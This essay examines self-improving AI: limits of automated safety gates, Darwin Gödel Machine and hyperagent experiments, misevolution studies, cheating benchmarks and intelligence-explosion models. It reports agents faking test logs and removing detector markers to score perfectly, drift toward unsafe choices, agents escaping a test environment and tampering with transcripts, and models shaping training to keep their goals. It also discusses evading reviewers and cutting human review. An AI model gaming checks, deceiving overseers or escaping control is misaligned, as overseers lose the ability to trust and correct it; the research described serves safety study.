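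Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, add the condition that a rewrite must keep the system's capacity below a cap, as well as do better on validation data. In learning theory, capacity means roughly how many different patterns a system can fit. Without a cap, a system could keep growing until it fitted any data it received, and its success on old data would no longer be good evidence about new data. Wang and colleagues prove that the usual learning guarantees survive self-modification only if the capacity the system can reach is limited. Capacity in this sense isn't the same as capability, so the AI could still become more capable under the cap. But a system whose top-level goal was to become more capable would have a reason to remove the cap whenever it prevented an improvement.

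A sound gate can still accept a dangerous rewrite if J measures only capability. To protect people, either J has to include the harm a rewrite might do, or a separate gate has to check for it.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies a separate gate of this kind. The gate may see a million proposals, and its chance of accepting any given unsafe one must be no more than one in a million. If it classifies proposals by their measurable features, its success depends on how much those features differ between safe and unsafe proposals. When the features follow two bell curves with averages one standard deviation apart, even the best possible classifier would accept only about 87 out of a million safe proposals. By the same formula, it would accept about 60% of them if the gap were five standard deviations. Scrivens reports gaps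 of less than 0.1 in three test systems, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth for systems like those.

A gate that proves each change safe avoids this limit. Scrivens's main example applies to small changes to a system already known to be safe. If a change of size 1 can shift the system's behaviour by at most 2, and the nearest unsafe behaviour is 10 away, then every change smaller than 5 is safe. In a trial on GPT-2, a small, old language model, such a gate accepted about 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, although this relied on an estimate of how sensitive the model was. This kind of gate might suit fine-tuning, but it would be of little use for an AI replacing its whole architecture.

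### Could people decide which changes to allow?

Developers could allow only certain kinds of self-improvement, such as software updates or extra memory. In *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, an interview by Creighton (2019), Kumar doubts that this would be much easier than making all self-improvement safe. He argues that preventing even one specific kind of modification would take a very deep understanding of self-improvement, probably deep enough to make all of it safe.

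Kumar's argument applies most strongly to a ban on self-modification, because an AI might get around the ban by building a separate program, as Omohundro warned. A short list of permitted changes is easier to enforce, as Scrivens's example suggests, but Kumar thinks such lists avoid the real problem. He wants an agent that can build another agent too capable for people to assess in advance, which means trusting the first agent to reason correctly about the safety of the second. People would have to trust an unrestricted self-improver in this way from its first rewrite.

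Moser and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only to gates that are computer programs, so it places no limit on a gate that consults a person. They treat this as a reason to keep part of the decision outside the automated loop. But human reviewers can still be wrong. An AI that could predict its reviewers fairly well could sometimes get a bad rewrite approved by making it look good in whatever they were likely to examine.

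A human reviewer who spends an hour on a rewrite can miss a fault that takes a month to appear, just as an automatic test can. If an AI proposed 1,000 rewrites a day, reviewing each for an hour would take 125 people working eight-hour days, and they would have to understand code written by an AI that might program better than they do.

The advantage of human reviewers is that they can use a different standard from the AI's. They can reject a rewrite precisely because it would make the AI more capable. That decision would be an obstacle to an AI whose top-level goal was to improve itself, so relying on the reviewers would be safe only while the AI could neither mislead nor bypass them.

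## What have experiments with self-rewriting agents found?

Most of the self-rewriting agents that researchers have built edit their own code, run tests and keep the changes that look useful. They do this without a proof or a human reviewer for each change. The best-known, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after the Gödel machine but uses a test score in place of a proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

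Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a Python program that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model stayed the same throughout, but the agent could rewrite the program around it. Each round had four steps:

1. The system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
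2. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature, and wrote that feature into its code to make a child.
3. The child tried ten coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest children then tried another 140.
4. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Otherwise, the system discarded it.

To see how the first step spreads the search, suppose an agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent with a score of 50% and four children would get a weight of 10. One with a score of 30% and no children would get a weight of 30, so the system would choose the weaker agent three times as often.

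The fourth step is very lenient. A child that did worse than its parent still joined the archive, because it might lead to something better later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace a single piece of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best one.

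Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. The edited agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the better agents in the full system were also better at producing further improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires. The full system's gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. Gains sometimes carried over much less to a different benchmark. The best agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only slightly above the original agent's 20.0%.

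### A perfect score without a solution

When its input became very long, the model inside these agents sometimes made up the results of a tool it had not used. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, a company that helped build the system, describes a case in which the model wrote a log of passing tests without running any. The log then became part of the model's input, so the model later treated its changes as tested.

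The researchers asked the system to fix the problem of faked tool results. They added markers to the log whenever a real tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. An agent could score up to 2 points, the first for not faking results and the second for actually using tools every time it called the model.

In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite being instructed not to change them. The detector found nothing because the model no longer had any markers to copy, but the model could still invent results.

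The agent may not have disabled the check on purpose. A comment in its new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", which sounds like ordinary tidying. But the system still rewarded the edit, and a search that tries enough edits can find one like this without any agent intending to cheat.

The detector was outside the agent's reach, and the researchers had hidden its code. They found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see it, which supports Moser and colleagues' view that hiding a gate's code helps in practice. Hiding the code wasn't enough here, because the agent controlled the evidence the detector relied on. Everitt and colleagues describe the same weakness in their work on tampering with a measure's input.

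People caught the problem by reading the system's record of every change. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect but preventing such attempts will take more work. One bad edit among thousands would be harder to find, particularly if the agent's code had become difficult to understand.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that turned test results into an instruction about what to improve next. People had written that step and designed it for coding. The system also depended on its tests measuring the skill it needed to edit itself. Coding tests do this, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

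*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project with the same first author, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes and makes changes to any part of the program, including itself. In the main experiments, people still set the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the hyperagent could not change them.

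The researchers tried hyperagents on several kinds of work:

- **Coding:** The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This was a similar gain to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, without a design made specially for coding.
- **Reviewing papers:** Hyperagents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Their median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an agent that people had designed.
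- **Training robots:** Hyperagents wrote the reward functions that taught a simulated four-legged robot to move. Their score on a new task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function.

Part of the rise from 0% in reviewing papers came from learning how to submit an answer, because the first agent scored nothing for failing to give its answers in the required format. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was 59% to 75%, which includes the human-designed agent's 63%.

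A better test of recursive self-improvement is whether the meta agents became better at improving other agents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robot training, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent made no progress in a typical run, but the ones developed on the earlier tasks raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Transferring only the meta agents gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task agents, so most of the benefit came from the meta agents.

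The experienced meta agents had written themselves a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing their conclusions. In one note, the meta agent wrote that a recent version accepted 94% of papers after an earlier correction had gone too far, and it planned a stricter prompt. Tracking scores and storing conclusions are general methods, so they also helped with grading mathematics.

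The advantage was much smaller in a longer run where every agent could keep improving itself. After 200 rounds, agents that started with the transferred hyperagents scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave the agents a head start, but this experiment doesn't show that their progress kept accelerating. Zhang and colleagues also say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

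The researchers ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computing power. They hid the final test tasks from the agents, recorded every prompt, tool call, code change and result, and published the logs. They acknowledge that hiding the final tests does not stop an agent from gaming the scores that guide its development. They also expect isolation and human oversight to become harder to maintain as such systems become more capable.

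### A safe rewrite can become unsafe

A test can also fail because the rules change after an agent passes it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that decide whether a requested action is allowed. (Yunbei Zhang led this work, and Jenny Zhang led the two projects above.) Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them cheaper to run, but the models themselves did not change.

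The original program checked a user's permission before every action. A version that used less computation could remember the answer and check again only when the version number on the user's access token, a digital pass, changed. This version passed all the original tests. The researchers then added a rule that let one person's permission depend on another's.

Suppose an assistant can open a file because a manager has delegated access. If the manager loses access, the assistant should lose it too, but the version number of the assistant's token stays the same, so the more efficient program would still let the assistant open the file. The original program would refuse because it checks the permission every time.

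The main experiment used 48 separate histories of rewrites, built with parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar open-source system. The researchers revealed the new rule after eight rounds of fully tested improvement. In 22 of the 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program even though its archive contained a correct one. It was still ranking programs by their scores from before the rule changed.

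The researchers then compared continuing with the old scores against testing the archived programs again and updating their scores. They also used independent tests that combined events in new ways. After 60 rounds of editing, the results for the 48 histories were:

| Scores used | Unsafe on the original tests | Fully correct on the original tests | Unsafe on the independent tests | Fully correct on the independent tests |
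|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The "original tests" are the researchers' main set, which they had updated for the new rule. A program can be safe without being fully correct if it refuses actions it should allow. Refreshing the scores solved most of the problem, often by selecting a good program that already existed. The three remaining failures came from situations the main tests missed. Better tests could find more of these, although no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible program.

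Which program the system retests also matters. In a related experiment with 72 histories, retesting only the program that would serve as the next parent left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the program that was about to run left none on the main tests. An agent can therefore make good progress on a repair while the faulty version is still running.

A gate can even detect a failure and leave the faulty program running. Suppose the current program fails its tests, the system generates two replacements, and both fail too. A rule that keeps the current program unless a replacement passes will then keep the faulty one. This happened 14 times in a comparison that used two language models as editors. Switching back to the original program restored safety every time, and keeping the current program never did.

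The original program was also a better starting point for repairs. Six rounds of editing the current version left 14 of 42 faulty programs unsafe, while editing the original version instead left one of the same 42 unsafe. The difference varied with the model making the edits, and one model repaired all its programs either way.

Self-improvement still had benefits with these precautions in place. In a larger set of trials, full testing and rollback to a version that passed the current tests each ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing. If a program's running cost fell from $100 a day to $57, and the tests cost $430, the savings would take ten days to cover the tests.

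Zhang and colleagues gave their systems a correct program to return to, told them when the rules had changed, and assumed that the tests were right. A developer may have none of these advantages. An unrestricted self-improver could also decide whether to retest an upgrade. Losing permission to use a file would matter to it only if the loss affected its capability, so it might have no reason to replace a fast program that ignored the new rule.

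### Harmful drift in ordinary agents

Some agents become less safe as they improve, even when nobody changes the rules. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied four ways an agent can change: training its own model, storing memories, creating or collecting tools, and reorganising its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent solved programming problems for three rounds and saved lessons from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search started with an agent that wrote one answer and looked for a sequence of steps that would do better on coding tasks. Neither procedure aimed to make the agent more willing to do harm. The researchers tested both agents on requests for harmful code before and after the changes, then tried a simple fix.

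| What changed | Measurement | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and picked the best one. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which could be more dangerous when the request was for harmful code. The researchers added an instruction to consider safety at that step. They also instructed the memory agent to treat past experience as a reference, not a rule. Both instructions helped, but neither agent became as safe as it had been at the start.

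Agents also learned from their memories to chase good ratings. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with success, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped. In another test, a medical agent that had previously succeeded by reassuring people told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths.

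Across 40 such cases, leading models often chose whatever had earned good feedback before, even when it was bad for the user or the business. The same models made no unsafe choices in these tests when they had no memories. Telling the models to think independently reduced the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Self-training caused a more gradual decline in safety. Shao and colleagues tested models that created their own coding problems and learned by solving them. The models became less safe as training continued, although the problems weren't explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Another agent, which practised using a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its caution about phishing websites.

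The tool experiments showed that an agent can add a dangerous part to itself by accident. When agents created a tool for one task and reused it for another, an average of 65.5% of the cases were unsafe. When they imported software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. Telling that model to check for danger raised its refusals to 69.0%. These figures don't measure a decline from an earlier level, so they are weaker evidence of drift than the memory and workflow results.

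It isn't clear that any of these agents acquired a new goal. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests may only have lost a useful habit. But that distinction may not make people much safer when an AI keeps changing itself, because a concern for safety that doesn't affect the score can disappear without the AI deciding to remove it.

### Would a better model cheat less?

The model that powered the Darwin Gödel Machine is now old, and some newer ones cheat much less on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, compares 20 models on how often they exploit a loophole or break a rule to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

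*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The other results varied widely. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can therefore greatly reduce cheating, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily cheat more.

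But a self-improver has to avoid cheating over many rewrites, and small risks add up quickly. If each rewrite had an independent 0.8% chance of involving a cheat, the chance of at least one in 100 rewrites would be about 55%. At 4.1%, it would be about 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because Gray Swan did not test self-modification and a gate might catch some of the cheats. The real figures could be higher or lower.

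Results also depend on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity problems. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

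InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A self-improving AI that trained its successor on results obtained by cheating might therefore pass on this broader misbehavior as well as a misleading score.

### Could a model influence its successor?

A model might also influence its successor through how it behaves during training. Suppose a model believes one answer is right but knows that training rewards another. It could give the rewarded answer so that training changes it less, which could preserve its existing goals whether they are good or bad.

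Such a model would resemble Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which protects its present goal. Its answers would already affect how training changed its parameters, so it wouldn't need permission to edit them itself.

This would make a gate less reliable, because people use a model's answers to judge it and decide whether to change it. If the model chooses those answers for their effect on its successor, a good answer is weaker evidence of a good model. In an AI whose top-level goal was self-improvement, the same behaviour could protect that goal from people trying to replace it.

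### What people still controlled

None of these systems could improve itself without restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's goal was close to self-improvement, because its developers used coding scores as a sign of how well it could improve itself. But people chose the scores, the underlying model and the rule for selecting parents. Hyperagents could change more of how they improved themselves, but people set their tasks. In an additional, preliminary experiment, the researchers also let them change the rule for selecting parents.

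Most of the agents changed only the code, memory or instructions around a fixed language model. Ren and colleagues describe updates to the model itself as more lasting, because they can build an improvement into how the agent handles many tasks. The self-training systems in the misevolution study did update their models, but people had designed the training method and chosen its purpose.

An unrestricted self-improver could change all of these things. It could rewrite the detector instead of removing the markers that the detector relied on. It could also delete the record of its changes, and people discovered the problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine from such a record.

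The experiments were also short. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its developers don't know whether a longer run would have kept producing better agents.

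## How fast could abilities grow, and would there be time to correct mistakes?

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine could run it for two weeks and then read its logs, because the system couldn't stop them. People could also survive building a self-improving AI with a flawed goal if they noticed and fixed the flaw before the AI could resist. How long they would have depends on how quickly its abilities grew.

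Suppose people need three months to notice a flaw in the AI and three more to repair it, and that the AI could resist them after two years of progress at today's pace. At that pace, people would have 18 months to spare. If progress were four times as fast, the AI would be able to resist in six months, just as they finished the repair. At ten times today's pace, it would be able to resist in about ten weeks, before anyone had noticed the flaw.

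Faster progress also leaves fewer chances to learn from smaller mistakes. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger jumps between models would give us less experience with moderately powerful ones. A single AI with bad goals might also corrupt all of its successors.

People had time to respond after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the response worked because OpenAI still controlled the computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the roughly 1,200 agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the break-in, the company shut down the service it used to run training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

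### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

All current measurements concern AI that helps people build better AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is a more informative measure. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

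Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a separate Claude judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. But when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

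By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

It is harder to tell how much this speeds up progress. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. People may overestimate such gains. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the median estimates were that AI made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their output, but some of his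 colleagues disagree.

If researchers work several times faster, AI progress may speed up by less, because they still have to wait for experiments and share a limited supply of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work closer to 40 times as fast.

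The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

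That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In August, the company had said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

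Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research. Epoch AI links the speedup to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress.

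The next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Even with a lot of this help, overall progress might not speed up if each new improvement was harder to find than the last.

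### The feedback loop and its obstacles

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, examine what would happen if AI did all of this work. Better AI would do more research, and do it faster, which would produce still better AI. They focus on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

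OpenAI alone could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers. It can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per day, and in one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human up to one workday. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI can do expert-level research without using more computing power than today's models.

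They identify four frictions that could slow the loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and a larger workforce duplicates more of its own work.
- **Compute and data.** Researchers need chips to run experiments and data to train models.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** People might still have to do part of the work.
- **Slow processes.** Some steps take a long time however clever the researchers are.

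The evidence on whether compute would limit growth is mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already learn some things about large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this.

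Data could also run short, because after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research also provides fast feedback of this kind, so a shortage of data may limit a self-improver's skill at biology much more than its skill at improving itself.

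Even a few tasks that are hard to automate can limit the overall speed-up. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 10.9, which is only about nine times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. In one theoretical model, explosive growth is still possible if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough, but nobody knows which tasks will remain hard to automate.

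Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on slow processes. The most important of these is probably training, which can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the wait by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's researchers, when they assessed Anthropic, saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence about the near future, when people will probably still be doing part of the work.

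### When does progress speed itself up?

Diminishing returns, measured by r (the returns to research effort), are the friction that researchers have studied most. If r is 1, doubling the total research effort so far doubles software efficiency. More generally, doubling efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much total effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

After full automation, the workforce grows too. Doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the effort twice as fast. In this simplest model, each doubling therefore takes

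2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much effort but has only twice the workforce, so it takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly training software becomes twice as efficient. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
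|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 21 months | 111 months |
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 72% | 1 week | 15 months |

Progress slows down if r is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

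Chan and colleagues calculate the speed-up with a more general model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means extra researchers help more, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. In this model, r is λ/β, and the simpler formula is the case where λ is 1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

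A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would increase their output about 2.6 times, although Chan and colleagues expect larger teams to duplicate work. Ord's version of the model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. But r could still be about right, because a history of steady growth mainly reveals the ratio of λ to β. With the same r and a λ of 1, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

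The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. They come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they may count gains that depended on more chips as software progress. On the other hand, most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Researchers also had to use rough measures of labour, such as the number of people publishing papers in a field.

### How long does one round take?

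If r is 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Nobody expects this, and Ord shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous, when in practice an AI has to finish building a better version before that version can help.

He calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than a day, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large each gain is.

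Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. An agent might redesign the software surrounding its language model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Training a better model takes much longer.

But a minimum generation time may not give people much more time. Suppose r is 1.9 and no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take about 13 months, as before, and the next five take a month each, so ten doublings take 18 months instead of 15. After that, efficiency doubles every month, which is an increase of about 4,000 times each year. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

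He expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence because of poor training data, the limits of neural networks or flaws in the AI that started the process. But people might not be able to predict which kind of growth they will face. Strong returns could later weaken and weak ones could recover, so measurements over a short period can't show which kind of growth will follow.

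### What if the AI spent everything on improving itself?

Chan and colleagues consider companies that automate their research, and Ord considers feedback loops in general. Neither analyzes an AI that controls its own budget and whose top-level goal is to improve itself, but their models suggest some ways that case would differ.

Suppose a company uses a quarter of its compute to run AI researchers and much of the rest to serve customers, while a self-improver uses all of it to run AI researchers. In the simplest model, the self-improver would get four times as much research done, so every doubling would take a quarter as long. This would not change r, so if r were 0.8, progress would still slow down over time, but ten doublings would take about 28 months instead of 111. The company would need an r of 1.2 to go that fast. An AI could therefore become dangerous quickly even if diminishing returns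 eventually stopped its progress.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the AI would also need compute for experiments and training. It might also keep using some compute to serve customers, if their payments bought more chips than serving them required.

The AI would also have a reason to get more compute from elsewhere. The estimates of r assume a roughly fixed supply, so they could understate how fast such an AI would progress. If it bought new chips, it would have to wait for factories to make them, but stealing access to existing computers could be much faster.

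The AI would also have an obvious reason to cut human review. If a round takes six weeks of computing and six weeks of review, removing the review doubles the pace but removes people's best chance to notice a flaw. The AI might keep some tests for its own benefit, since a bad rewrite could damage its abilities. Confirming small improvements takes a lot of testing, so a careful self-improver might be slower than a reckless one.

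No direct evidence shows how these effects would combine. The estimates of r are based on the work of human researchers, whose companies also wanted products and profits. The self-rewriting agents in experiments could not choose their own budgets, and the longest hyperagent runs did not show that progress kept accelerating.

There is also little evidence about how quickly people would notice a flawed goal. Even measuring an AI's abilities takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. At ten times today's pace, AI would make about three years' worth of progress in that time.

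## Is it right to build it because of the benefits, or because others will?

Some people who work on self-improving AI agree that it could be extremely dangerous. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and worked with Chan and colleagues to examine the risk of an intelligence explosion. In 2026 he co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the dangers but gives three reasons for going ahead. He thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, and that self-improving methods can make AI safer.

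### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Clune hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without destroying ecosystems, and give everyone an almost free personal education. He writes about parents who lose children to leukaemia. He expects serious disruption along the way, but doesn't put numbers on the benefits or the risks.

He compares building superintelligence with never having it. The comparison changes if people could build it later and more safely. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 50 million deaths a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Waiting ten years would then mean 500 million preventable deaths, or about 6% of 8 billion. If only people alive today count, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about six percentage points, for example from 15% to 8%. Counting future generations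 would make the case for waiting much stronger, and so would getting some of the cures from AI that doesn't improve itself.

Clune could reply that nobody knows whether waiting would reduce the risk. A ten-year delay would help only if people used it to learn how to control such a system, and they might learn more slowly without advanced AI to study. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause, but it is also a reason to find out, before deciding, how much a delay would reduce the risk.

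The argument also depends on somebody being able to direct the AI's abilities against disease and poverty. An AI whose top-level goal was to improve itself might sell medicines for a while to pay for processors, then stop when it had a better source of income. The benefits Clune describes are therefore a reason to build a self-improving AI that serves a purpose people have set, not an unrestricted one.

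### Will somebody build it anyway?

Clune believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI. He concludes that the best thing he can do is help make it safe, and that people who care about safety should be among those building it.

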